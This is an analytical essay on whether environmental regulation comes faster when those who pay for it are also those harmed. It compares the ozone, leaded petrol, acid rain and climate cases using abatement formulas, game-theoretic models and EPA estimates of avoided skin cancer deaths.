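# Does environmental regulation come faster when those who pay are also those harmed?

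## The claim, the four cases and how to tell them apart

Environmental regulation is the set of laws and treaties by which governments limit pollution. Its pace varies widely. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere, only thirteen years after the first scientific paper on the danger. Rich countries took the lead out of petrol, and Europe and North America cut the sulphur that had acidified their lakes, but global emissions of the gases that warm the climate have yet to begin a sustained fall. One explanation is that governments regulate a harm sooner, and more strictly, when the people who pay for the rule would otherwise suffer the harm themselves.

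Some writers apply this idea to voters and others to whole countries. The economist Christopher Knittel, writing in the Los Angeles Times in 2019, applied it to voters, arguing that politicians curb pollutants that do their damage close to the source because the people who elect them live with that damage. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, applies it to countries. The industrialised states that emitted ozone-destroying chemicals were at high latitudes, near the growing polar ozone holes, so the emitters were also the likely victims. The worst climate damage, however, will probably fall on poorer countries nearer the equator. The two versions can give different answers, since a country may both pay for regulation and suffer the harm while different people within it do each.

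### Proximity and overlap

Proximity of harm means how near a harm is to a given person in time, in place and in relation (oneself, one's child, a stranger). A harm is often near in one of these respects and distant in another. Skin cancer from ozone loss occurs at home, but long after the exposure that causes it, a delay epidemiologists call latency. Sulphur from British power stations fell on Norway and Sweden soon after it left the chimney. A parent who worries about a baby's old age is thinking about someone very close, but a time far in the future.

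Legal Planet suspects that the threat of cancer made the ozone treaty seem more urgent than action on climate change because almost everyone in a rich country knows somebody who has died of cancer. A *New York Times* editorial had attributed that urgency to the prospect of mass cancer deaths, but the Legal Planet post points out that those cancers also lay in the future.

Overlap is the degree to which the people who pay for a rule are also those who would suffer the harm without it. A 30-year-old who pays a little more for a refrigerator, and so avoids a melanoma at 70, has complete overlap, although the harm is forty years away. The harm was close to a fisherman on a Norwegian lake polluted by British smoke, but there was no overlap because British electricity customers would have paid to clean the smoke. An experiment in which people care less about the next decade than about the next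 week is therefore evidence about proximity, and doesn't show whether overlap speeds up regulation.

Even in the model case of ozone, those who paid and those who were harmed overlapped less than its reputation implies. The World Meteorological Organization release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that projects the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Someone aged 40 when the treaty was signed in 1987 would be 93 in 2040. That person still benefited, because the treaty kept the layer from thinning further in the meantime, but a good part of the protection went to people who were children or not yet born in 1987. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) lists this problem of fairness between generations among seven features that ozone loss and climate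 change share.

### Who finally pays: the case of leaded petrol

Economists use "incidence" to mean who finally bears a cost or harm, regardless of who is first charged or blamed. Leaded petrol is an example. Refiners added lead compounds to petrol because, as the BBC's *Climate change* explains, the additives made it burn more efficiently. The exhaust carried lead particles that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes and impaired children's mental development. A rule against lead first raises costs for refiners, who must make the fuel in a more expensive way. But every refiner faces the same rule and drivers have no ready alternative to petrol, so drivers pay most of the extra cost through higher pump prices, and their children breathe cleaner air.

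Across the whole population, the people who pay are largely the people harmed, but the overlap is only partial for individuals. A driver without children pays but gains less, and a family without a car gains but pays almost nothing. The firm that sells the lead additive loses its market and can't pass the loss on to anyone, which gives it a reason to fight the regulation that no motorist shares.

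An external cost falls on somebody other than the person whose decision causes it. Lead in exhaust is one, since the lead from any one car mostly harms other people. A driver who was the only one to buy clean fuel could not protect a child, and each driver could free-ride on protection that others paid for. Under a rule that binds all drivers, each pays a little and every child benefits from everyone's cleaner exhaust. Overlap between those who pay and those harmed therefore does little to make people clean up voluntarily, but it can give a majority of them a reason to want the rule.

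### Costs, benefits and years

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a rule with the monetary value of the harm it prevents. Analysts first have to settle two things, both of which bear on the claim.

One is how to treat time. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces a future benefit to compare it with one today. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years counts as *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now. At 3 percent, $1,000 of avoided harm counts as $744 if the harm is ten years off, $228 at fifty years and $52 at a hundred. At 7 percent, the fifty-year figure drops to $34. Discounting therefore shrinks the harms with long latency most. The usual defence, which Sunstein mentions, is that later generations will probably be richer, and that money spent now may leave them with less.

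The other question is whose harm to include. Finus (2004), in a survey of research on environmental treaties, defines the method as a way to find the best *global* level of pollution control. A government may instead count only the harm to its own residents. Suppose a rule costs a country 20 and prevents harm worth 100 across the world. If half of that harm would have fallen on the country's residents, the country gets a benefit of 50 for a cost of 20, so it has good reason to act. If only a tenth would have, the benefit is 10, and a purely self-interested government refuses the rule even though it would leave the world 80 better off. If a new substitute cuts the cost to 5, the country gains from the rule in both cases. A cheap substitute can therefore lead to quick regulation, just as overlap between those who pay and those harmed might.

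Sunstein argues that the United States judged both treaties by their costs and benefits to Americans, and that its choices largely decided the fate of both. By the American government's estimates, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls ozone-depleting chemicals, was worth carrying out even if no other country did the same. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for wealthy nations, looked like a bad deal even if everyone complied. Sunstein does not endorse these figures and uses them only to describe what officials believed. He notes in a footnote that the Reagan administration's ozone analysis used a fairly low discount rate, which might suggest some altruism towards people not yet born, but these were "future generations of Americans". On this account, the calculation included future Americans but was not driven by effects on foreigners.

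Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that nobody can meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change. This is a serious objection to using it to guide policy, but it weakens Sunstein's historical point less, because officials can act on a poor calculation as readily as on a good one.

### Four cases and their dates

In the ozone case, the damage came mainly from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer recovers slowly. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the Antarctic hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years, attributed its size to the weather, and still expects recovery later this century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions of industrial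 feedstock chemicals, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Motorists used leaded petrol from 1922 until July 2021, when service stations in Algeria stopped selling it (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). Warnings about it had begun by 1924, according to NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021).

*The end of acid rain* (Works in Progress, 2023) is the fullest short history of acid rain. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to sulphuric acid in rain. The acid draws aluminium out of the soil and into lakes, where it poisons fish and the creatures they eat. The chemist Robert Angus Smith began sampling British rain in 1852 and named the problem in 1872. In 1963 researchers set up a monitoring network in a New Hampshire forest, and their first samples had a pH of 3.7, about eighty times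 as acidic as normal rain (pH 5.6). Later that decade the Swedish scientist Svante Odén used samples from 600 lakes to link the acid to falling fish catches.

The national limits in the table are early and well known: the US ban on most CFC spray cans; West Germany's petrol lead act and the American rule that followed it; West Germany's ordinance on large furnaces and the US acid rain law; and Britain's Climate Change Act.

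| | Ozone loss | Leaded petrol | Acid rain | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scientific warning | 1974 | 1924 | 1852–1872; ecological damage in the 1960s | 1896 |
| Early national limit | 1978 (US) | 1971 (West Germany), 1973 (US) | 1983 (West Germany), 1990 (US) | 2008 (Britain) |
| First binding treaty limit | 1987, Montreal | None worldwide; a regional one in 1998 | 1985, Helsinki | 1997, Kyoto (in force 2005) |
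| Present state | Emissions down by over 95%; Antarctic recovery in about 2066 or later | Off sale worldwide since 2021 | Sulphur dioxide down 84% in Europe by 2021 and over 90% in the US by 2019; still high in many middle-income countries | No sustained fall in global emissions |
| Sources for warnings, treaties and present state | Sunstein, WMO, Down To Earth | NDTV, UNEP | Works in Progress | Sunstein, for the dates |

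How fast regulation came depends heavily on the starting date. West Germany's law on lead came 47 years after the warning of 1924, and the last filling station stopped selling leaded petrol 97 years after it. Lead is a quick case only if we start counting decades later, once regulators and scientists had worn down the industry's resistance. For acid rain, West Germany's furnace rules came 111 years after Smith coined the term, or about twenty after Odén's work on lakes.

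The speed of climate regulation depends on the starting date. Kyoto came a century after 1896. But Works in Progress dates the public's general awareness of climate change to the 1990s, and counting from then, the world had a treaty in under ten years, faster than Montreal. The climate rules were less strict, though. After Montreal, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals almost ended. Sunstein describes Kyoto as a treaty that China ratified without taking on any obligation to cut emissions, that the United States rejected and that many members were not complying with, while world emissions were set to keep rising. A test that recorded only the year of the first treaty would miss this difference.

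Falling emissions are also an unreliable measure of regulation. Mostly because of an economic downturn, Britain's sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by more than 20 percent from their 1970 peak before the government did much about acid rain. The safest comparisons are probably between places that had the same science at the same time, because the choice of starting date doesn't affect them.

### Rival explanations

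Climate differs from the other cases in more than overlap. The difference cited most often is cheap substitutes: the firms that made CFCs already had replacements on sale or in development, and power stations could keep burning coal if they fitted scrubbers, which strip sulphur from flue gas. CFCs also came from a handful of diversified chemical companies, which had less to lose than an industry that earns nearly all its revenue from fossil fuels. A third difference is visible evidence. Satellite maps of a hole over Antarctica and lakes without fish are hard to dispute, whereas storms and droughts also happen without global warming. Knittel pointed to this lack of a "smoking gun" in the Los Angeles Times.

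The literature offers several other explanations. Magraw thinks the range of activities that cause climate change, and of the measures needed to deal with it, is a large part of the explanation. Legal Planet adds people's dread of cancer. National income may also matter, because people seek cleaner air once they have enough energy. A treaty may fail because its members cannot enforce it, or because polluting industry moves to countries outside it.

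That makes seven or more rival explanations for four cases, and ozone scores well on nearly all of them, so the table cannot show which is right. Looking inside a single case does not always help either. According to Works in Progress, Britain resisted sulphur cuts through much of the 1980s but had accepted them by the 1990s. In between, evidence grew of damage within Britain, including at least 60 badly affected lakes and dieback in beech forests. Over the same period, the state electricity board, which had been the main obstacle inside government, lowered its estimate of the cleanup cost. Either the clearer overlap between those paying and those harmed or the lower estimated cost might have been enough to change Britain's position.

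### What would count against the claim

The claim worth testing is that when two harms are similar in size, equally well understood and equally cheap to prevent, governments act sooner and harder on the one with more overlap between those who pay and those harmed. Overlap alone is not enough to bring regulation. Drivers' children breathed lead from fuel in 1930 just as they did in 1970, so the overlap existed long before the rules. Children in Algeria were still breathing it long after rich countries had banned leaded fuel, and the BBC attributes the delay in developing countries to leaded fuel being cheaper to make.

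Some results would count against that too. If power plants whose smoke blows over a border were as clean as similar plants whose smoke does not, overlap would have little effect. The same would be true if voters accepted equal costs to protect strangers abroad, or people not yet born, as to protect themselves.

The behaviour of countries offers a further check. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, sort states by how vulnerable they are to a problem and how much it would cost them to reduce it. They expect vulnerable states with low costs to be "pushers" for strict treaties and less vulnerable states with high costs to be "draggers", though they consider this only a partial explanation. Britain fits the pattern poorly. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point out that it was much more reluctant than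 the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, yet actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Britons had good reason to fear skin damage from a thinner ozone layer. Perhaps British costs differed enough from American ones to explain the reversal, and a single country proves little. But the claim would be in serious doubt if many countries resisted action on harms to their own residents while pressing for action on harms to other people.

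## What theory predicts when the payer is not the victim

Whether a country like Britain counts against the claim depends on how much its government would do out of self-interest alone. Economists find this amount with a short calculation that also shows how overlap, delay and cost combine.

### One government's choice

Suppose a country cuts its emissions by *a* tonnes. It makes the cheapest cuts first, so every further tonne costs more than the last. The simplest formula for the total cost is *c*·*a*²/2, where a larger *c* means a more expensive clean-up. The next tonne then costs *c*·*a*. Each tonne cut prevents damage worth *D* across the world. A share *s* of that damage, the domestic share, would have fallen on the country's own residents.

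If the government counts only its own residents, a tonne is worth *s*·*D* to it. It keeps cutting while the next tonne costs less than that, and stops when *c*·*a* equals *s*·*D*. So it cuts

*a* = *s*·*D* / *c*

tonnes. A government that counted damage everywhere would go on to *D* / *c*. Self-interest therefore produces a fraction *s* of the effort that would be best for the world.

If *D* is 100 and *c* is 2, the best choice for the world is to cut 50 tonnes, but a government with a domestic share of 0.1 cuts only 5. Those 5 tonnes are the cheapest to cut, so they bring 19 percent of the net gain available to the world (475 out of 2,500). A government with a domestic share of 0.5 cuts 25 tonnes, which brings 75 percent of the gain. Most of the loss therefore comes from very small domestic shares.

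Much of a country's pollution can land abroad, even when people think of the pollutant as regional. Halkos and Hutton (1994), in *Optimal acid rain abatement policy in Europe*, report that only a third of the sulphur dioxide from British power plants and industrial boilers in 1990 came down in Britain.

If the damage comes 50 years after the emission, discounting reduces its weight to about 0.23 at 3 percent or 0.03 at 7 percent. The government with a domestic share of 0.1 then cuts 1.1 tonnes at 3 percent and 0.2 tonnes at 7 percent. A government that cared about the whole world and used the same 3 percent rate would cut about 11 tonnes instead of 50, so the gap between the two is still tenfold. Delay therefore reduces effort even when payers and victims overlap completely, and when they overlap poorly, the two effects multiply.

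The formula treats a country as one person who lives through the whole period, which is a weakness for slow harms. Someone who pays at age 60 will not be alive to suffer harm 50 years later. If voters care only about their own lifetimes, *s* excludes damage to compatriots not yet born, so payers and victims can overlap little even when the harm stays entirely inside the country.

Cost matters as much as overlap. Dividing *c* by ten raises the cut from 5 tonnes to 50, and so does raising the domestic share from 0.1 to 1.

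The smooth relation between the domestic share *s* and effort also depends on the cost curve. If every tonne costs the same to clean up, say 30, the government cleans up everything when *s* is above 0.3 and nothing when it is below. A study that found no difference in effort between shares of 0.5 and 0.9 would then be compatible with the theory.

### Two countries that pollute each other

Take two identical countries, each with the same costs and damage as before, and let half of each one's pollution land on the other. Acting alone, each cuts 25 tonnes. The best for the pair is 50 tonnes each. This table gives one country's net benefit for each combination:

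| | Neighbour cuts 25 | Neighbour cuts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **It cuts 25** | 1,875 | 3,125 |
| **It cuts 50** | 1,250 | 2,500 |

The country does better by cutting only 25, whatever its neighbour does. Both governments reason this way, so each ends up with 1,875 when each could have had 2,500. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the textbook chapter *Strategic Interactions and the Environment* uses acid rain as one of its examples.

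Together, the two countries pay the whole cost and suffer the whole harm, so the overlap between payers and victims is complete for the pair but only half for each government alone. Overlap therefore depends on who decides. A binding treaty can raise it without changing where the smoke goes, much as a rule on lead did for motorists who would not have bought clean petrol individually.

A treaty of mutual cuts only works if each country has cuts to offer, though. Mäler (1990), in *International Environmental Problems*, distinguishes this kind of reciprocal regional pollution from one-way pollution, where an upstream country harms a downstream one, and from global problems such as the greenhouse effect. A downstream country doesn't pollute its upstream neighbour, so it can offer money but not cuts. People living in 2100 can't offer either to people living now.

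### Mäler's acid rain game

In 1989 the economist Karl-Göran Mäler applied this reasoning to Europe in a model he called the acid rain game. He needed a cost curve for each country, a table of how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country, and a money value for the damage. Engineers could supply the costs and a European monitoring programme could supply the table, but nobody had a good estimate of the damage.

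Mäler therefore inferred how highly each government values sulphur damage from what it spends on cutting its last tonne. He assumed that each government already cuts sulphur up to the point where cutting another tonne would cost as much as the damage it would prevent at home. He then used the model to compare two outcomes. In one, each government does what is best for itself given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium). In the other, all of them minimise Europe's total cost of damage and clean-up.

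Halkos and Hutton report Mäler's finding that full cooperation would cut sulphur by 39 percent on average and bring a gain of 6,248 million Deutschmarks, about $2,000 million by their conversion. They repeated the exercise for 27 countries in the year 2000, using newer cost figures and assuming that damage grows faster than the acid that causes it. They found that cooperation raises the average cut from 5 percent to 11 percent and brings a gain of $45 million, about 2 percent of total costs.

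The two studies roughly agree on how much sulphur countries would remove together (4.5 million tonnes against 3.1 million), but differ widely on what this would be worth. Part of the gap comes from the assumed shape of the damage curve, and the studies also used different emission forecasts and deposition data. I would put little weight on either money figure. The basic prediction that governments acting alone cut too little is less affected, because it holds in both studies.

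Both versions also leave some countries worse off. In Halkos and Hutton's model, ten of the 27 countries would lose under the plan that is best for Europe as a whole. Belgium would lose most, followed by the Soviet Union, Britain and Czechoslovakia. West Germany would receive $37 million of the $45 million. If the plan could not make any country worse off, and there were no payments, the total gain would fall by about a third and the additional sulphur removed by more than half.

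However, this method can't test whether governments are self-interested, because it assumes they are in order to estimate damage. West Germany gains so much in the model because it was already cutting emissions far more than any other country in 1990. The calculation therefore assigns an unusually high value to damage in Germany. If the government had acted out of concern for Scandinavian lakes, the model would have counted that concern as damage to Germany.

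Halkos and Hutton modelled German reunification by giving East Germany, for the year 2000, the damage value they had inferred for West Germany. East Germany's self-interested cut in sulphur emissions rose from 1 percent to 34 percent. Austria, which now received less East German sulphur, cut its own emissions by 6 percent instead of 16. Austria's response is free-riding, which arises only when damage rises faster than pollution. Mäler assumed that damage rises in proportion to pollution, so in his model a neighbour's clean-up does not change the value of a country's own.

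*The acid rain game as a resource allocation process* (Kaitala, Mäler and Tulkens, 1993) presents a smaller version covering Finland, Russia and Estonia, divided into seven areas. In the best joint plan, the Kola region of Russia cuts its sulphur by 77 percent, because cuts there are cheap and the model values damage in neighbouring Northern Finland about twenty times as highly as damage in Kola. Northern Finland makes no additional cuts, because none of its sulphur lands in any other area. Its domestic share is therefore one, and its government's best choice is also the best choice for everybody, as the formula predicts.

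### Pushers, draggers and the countries in between

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta do without money values for damage. Between its pushers and draggers, their 1994 scheme has two mixed groups (abatement cost is the cost of reducing the pollution):

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

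Bystanders and intermediates should make demands between those of pushers and draggers. This is close to the formula, except that a country can be very vulnerable to other countries' smoke while its own emissions blow out to sea. Such a country has good reason to demand a strict treaty but little reason to clean up alone. The scheme therefore predicts what governments ask for in negotiations better than it predicts what they do on their own.

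*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002) measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates for ozone, and for acid rain by maps of critical loads, the amounts of acid that local soils and waters can take without damage. It reports that the predictions were largely right for ozone, but that for acid rain the scheme explained only the pushers well. Countries in the other three groups mostly did little about sulphur during the 1980s and early 1990s.

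Even in the ozone negotiations, two countries fit the scheme poorly. Given their vulnerability and costs, West Germany should have been a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end. Falling costs may explain part of this. West Germany announced an early phase-out of CFCs after its government concluded that replacements were nearly ready for almost all uses, and the scheme predicts such a shift when a country's costs go from high to low. But the scheme is harder to refute if countries can change category during the negotiations.

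Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also had limited data. They had no skin cancer rates from the mid-1970s for Austria or the Netherlands, and too few countries to control for other causes of skin cancer. For acid rain, they had to use 1991 maps to judge how vulnerable countries had been in 1985.

They also write that it became evident only after the Montreal Protocol that ozone thins most near the poles. If so, the closeness of rich, high-latitude countries to the ozone holes, which the Legal Planet post emphasised, cannot have been much of a motive for signing in 1987, though fear of skin cancer could still have been one.

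The scheme did worse on climate. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a test by Ian Rowlands, who in 1995 scored 24 countries on sea-level rise, agriculture and the cost of cutting emissions, and predicted which of three responses each would choose. Eleven behaved as predicted, only about three more than random guessing among three equally likely responses would give. The weak result may reflect how hard it was in 1995 to say who would suffer from climate change, but governments faced the same difficulty.

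Some critics propose leaving out vulnerability and explaining everything by cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta answer that it would then be hard to explain why any country accepts an expensive remedy. This seems right, though concern for foreigners would also explain why a country accepts one.

### Who organises inside the country

The analysis so far treats each country as a single decision-maker, but no country is one. In 1985 Britain's environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions, but Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Britain therefore nearly signed, though its lakes and power stations would have been the same either way.

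The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to think about such fights. He asked whether the costs and the benefits of a policy each fall on a few people or spread over many, and gave a name to the politics that results:

| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

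In interest-group politics, two organised sides fight each other. In client politics, a small group wins a favour at public expense and the public hardly notices. Majoritarian politics concerns measures that burden nearly everyone a little and help nearly everyone a little, so their passage depends largely on whether most people think them worthwhile. Pollution control is often entrepreneurial politics, in which a few firms lose a lot and millions of people gain a little. A pollution rule of this kind passes only if a campaigner, official or politician rouses the public, often after a scandal or disaster.

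Wilson's grid classifies policies by how widely their costs and benefits are spread, not by how much the payers and the victims overlap. The overlap was high for the rule against leaded petrol, and if only drivers had paid, the politics would have been majoritarian. But the additive maker also faced a concentrated loss, which made the politics entrepreneurial.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million households $10 and brings each of them $30 worth of better health, for a total net gain of $200 million. The rule also costs one firm $50 million. A household that gives $10 to the campaign for the rule might raise its chance of success by one in a million, which is worth two thousandths of a cent to that household. It is better off keeping the money and hoping that others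 give. If the firm spends $1 million on lobbying and lowers the chance of the rule by ten percentage points, it saves $5 million on average. So the households may lose even though all those who pay are also harmed, and their gain would be four times the firm's loss.

In the formula, lobbying works like a higher cost. If ministers give the polluter's costs five times their real weight, a country with complete overlap cuts 10 tonnes instead of 50. A country with no lobby and a domestic share of 0.2 also cuts 10, so someone who knew only the tonnage could not tell the two apart.

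Industry doesn't always lobby against rules, though. Firms that sell scrubbers or CFC substitutes profit from regulation, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that governments with such technology to sell favoured stricter treaties on both ozone and acid rain. In an earlier study, *Why Countries Support International Environmental Agreements*, Sprinz (1992) used opinion surveys, expert interviews and pollution data to test whether pollution flows and domestic politics affected European acid rain policy. He found support for both explanations, and neither is likely to be enough alone.

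The overlap claim does add something to Wilson's grid, because an entrepreneur has to rouse people who can then put pressure on the government. That is possible when the many who benefit are voters. When they are foreigners or people born in 2080, there may be many beneficiaries but hardly anyone to rouse on their own behalf.

### Overlap without action, and action without overlap

Weak organisation is only one reason why high overlap can fail to produce regulation. A government can respond only to damage it knows about, so the *D* in the formula is really perceived damage, and overlap that nobody has noticed should have no effect on policy. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept this point and suggest that China would favour much larger cuts in greenhouse gases if its leaders came to think its low-lying coasts were more vulnerable. West Germany changed its position on acid rain in the early 1980s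 after news of damage to its own forests.

Overlap is not necessary either, most obviously because governments can be altruistic. Suppose a government gives damage to outsiders a fraction *w* of the weight it gives damage at home. Its cut is then (*s* + *w*(1 − *s*))·*D* / *c*. With a domestic share of 0.1, a *w* of 0.2 raises the cut from 5 tonnes to 14. With a domestic share of 0.9, the same *w* raises it only from 45 to 46. Altruism therefore raises the cut most where overlap is lowest. If *w* reaches one, overlap has no effect.

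There is some evidence that some leaders act this way. In the 1990s, Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts in five industrialised countries. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's summary of the interviews, political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan appear to have pushed for cuts in carbon dioxide regardless of the cost or the evidence of harm. Their motives could have been altruism, ambition or something else.

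Those harmed can also pay the polluter to cut more. In the first example, raising the cut from 5 tonnes to 50 costs the polluting country a net 2,025 and brings everyone else 4,050, so any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. Kaitala and colleagues found a similar pattern around the Gulf of Finland. The joint plan was worth 688 million Finnish marks, but Estonia would lose by it without compensation. Sharing the gains so that no country had a reason to leave took 297 million marks in transfers. Finland has been willing to pay for clean-up in the Russian regions on its border.

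Such payments show that the polluter need not be the victim. But they are poor evidence against the overlap claim, because Finland is both payer and victim once it pays, even though the pollution comes from abroad.

Threats can work without creating any overlap between payers and victims. A tariff that cost the polluting country 20 for every tonne it failed to cut would raise its cuts from 5 tonnes to 15, even though its domestic share stayed at 0.1. Halkos and Hutton mention that trade negotiators in the early 1990s discussed sanctions against countries that spent little on pollution control. They also note that a country may accept a bad deal on one issue to get a good one on another. The textbook chapter describes a fishing dispute in the 1970s, when Iceland kept British trawlers out of a wider zone around its coast. Britain sent its navy and gave way only after Iceland threatened to close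 a major NATO base.

### Predictions that data could refute

The formula predicts how much more a plant should pollute if its smoke crosses a border than a plant with similar costs whose smoke stays at home. A self-interested government should require about half the tonnage of cuts when half the damage falls at home as when all of it does. If the government gives outsiders a weight of 0.2, it should require 60 percent. A much smaller difference between plants would mean that governments care a great deal about their neighbours, or that one national rule applies to every plant.

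Moving the decision to a higher level of government should affect how much pollution is cut, even when the science and technology stay the same. If two jurisdictions merge, or hand control of a shared river to a common authority, cuts should increase most in places where most of the pollution used to cross the border between them. Cuts should not change in places like Northern Finland, whose pollution harms nobody elsewhere. Equal increases in both kinds of place would suggest that something other than the overlap between those who pay and those harmed was responsible.

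A country's interests should also predict its behaviour better than whether it signed a treaty. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect a vulnerable country with low costs to comply with most of a treaty it never signed, and a dragger that did sign to comply with little or none of it. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if signatories with nothing to gain generally complied while vulnerable non-signatories ignored the treaty.

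Olson's argument implies that, among places where the people who pay for regulation are largely the people harmed, regulation should come later where a few firms stand to lose a great deal. Its timing should depend more on when those firms' resistance weakens than on when the harm begins.

The hardest case for the theory is a country with a tiny domestic share that makes expensive cuts without being paid or threatened. At a share of 0.01, self-interest justifies one percent of the best effort. The government's concern for outsiders could explain the rest, but if *w* can be set to whatever value fits, no policy could count against the theory. A fair test has to measure that concern separately, for instance from how people vote or what they do with their own money.

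## Skin cancer and children's lead: what the official accounts counted

The abatement formula depends on the damage, the share of it that falls at home and the cost of preventing it. American officials estimated all three for both CFCs and leaded petrol, and for CFCs they also grouped the victims by year of birth.

### What the ozone treaty was worth to Americans

Sunstein reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates of what the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

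| | All parties carry out the treaty | The US acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to Americans | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to Americans | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Under the Montreal Protocol, benefits to the United States were 170 times its costs. They would have been 65 times its costs even if every other country had gone on as before, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Sunstein infers from these figures that domestic self-interest drove American policy.

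The United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty. It used almost half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, but its share was falling. The projected ozone loss by 2050 was 15.7 percent without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted and 1.9 percent under the treaty. By 2100, acting alone would have reduced the loss only from 50 percent to 49. Sunstein also notes that in 1983 the American government, which had already banned CFCs in spray cans, asked other countries to do the same, so the proposal would have put new costs only on foreigners.

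The dates complicate this inference. The figures in the table cannot have persuaded anyone to negotiate, because they come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which the agency finished in August of that year, eleven months after the treaty was signed and four months after President Reagan ratified it.

In *Ozone Background Paper*, written for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in May 1987, Moore (1987) estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer. Moore valued the lives saved at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times as large. A further cut of 30 percent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion.

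Sunstein quotes a senior American official who called the Council's study a major break in the government's internal dispute, in which EPA wanted strict controls and the White House budget office was sceptical. A domestic calculation therefore did reach the decision-makers while they were deciding.

That does not show that self-interest was their motive, because a selfish government and an altruistic one make the same choice when benefits at home are a hundred times the cost.

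### How EPA reached $3,575 billion

EPA first projected how much CFC use would grow without controls and how much ozone would disappear. It then estimated how much more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground, and converted the extra radiation into extra cancers with the formula

change in cases = (1 + change in exposure)^*b* − 1.

The exponent *b* differs by cancer and by sex. For squamous cell cancer in men, a common and usually curable skin cancer, EPA set *b* at about 2, so 10 percent more radiation means about 21 percent more cases. For melanoma on a man's trunk or legs it was 0.31, so the same increase in radiation means 3 percent more cases.

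EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million, and avoided deaths made up $3,440 billion, or 96 percent, of the total estimated benefits. Preventing non-fatal skin cancers added $74 billion, preventing cataracts $3 billion, and preventing damage to crops, fisheries, plastics and ports $58 billion. Most of the deaths the treaty would prevent were from usually curable skin cancers, because EPA expected far more cases of these than of melanoma. Melanoma accounted for about 5 percent of the avoided deaths.

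Several of these inputs were guesses. The ozone model projected such large losses late in the century that EPA capped them at 50 percent. The $21 billion cost estimate assumed industry would adopt substitutes quickly, and slower adoption would have cost $40 billion. Changing either assumption would not come close to reversing the result.

### Most of the victims were not yet born

The Legal Planet post noted that the skin cancers lay in the future, and EPA's projections, which ran to 2165, show how far. Its tables divide the deaths among three groups, and adding the two types of skin cancer together gives these totals:

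| Year of birth | Extra deaths without controls | Deaths the treaty would prevent | Share of prevented deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already alive | 66,000 | 49,000 | 1% |
| 1986 to 2029 | 855,700 | 815,500 | 22% |
| 2030 to 2074 | 2,818,300 | 2,784,100 | 76% |
| Total | 3,740,000 | 3,648,600 | |

About 98 percent of the Americans whom uncontrolled CFCs would have killed, and nearly 99 percent of those the treaty would save, had not yet been born. Moore's memo also included people born through 2075 but did not separate them from people already alive.

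The harm comes late for several reasons. CFCs last so long that 38 percent of any CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, released today would still be in the air after 140 years. EPA expected emissions to grow until 2050 without limits. Skin cancer also takes a long time to appear because the risk builds up over a lifetime of exposure.

EPA described everyone born before 2075 as "ourselves, our children, and our children's children". For voters who expected to have grandchildren, the victims would be close relations, but those dying in 2120 would mostly not be the people who had paid more for refrigerators in 1990.

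By a rough calculation from EPA's numbers, the rule would have been worthwhile even if only people already alive were counted. At $3 million each, the 49,000 deaths prevented among them come to $147 billion before discounting. If those deaths would have occurred around 2050 on average, EPA's method would reduce this to between $105 billion and $120 billion. That is at least five times the low estimate of costs and more than twice the high one. If the United States had acted alone, it would have prevented 21,300 deaths in this group, worth about $50 billion after discounting, which is still more than either cost estimate.

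So a voter with no concern for anybody born after 1985 had a reason to support the treaty, even though about 99 percent of its benefit in lives went to others. Self-interest was therefore sufficient, but the explanation changes. The people who paid for the controls would have suffered only a small share of the harm, but the total harm was so large and the cost so low that this share was enough to justify paying. If controls on CFCs had cost $500 billion, only the benefits to people not yet born could have justified them.

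### The discount rate and fairness between generations

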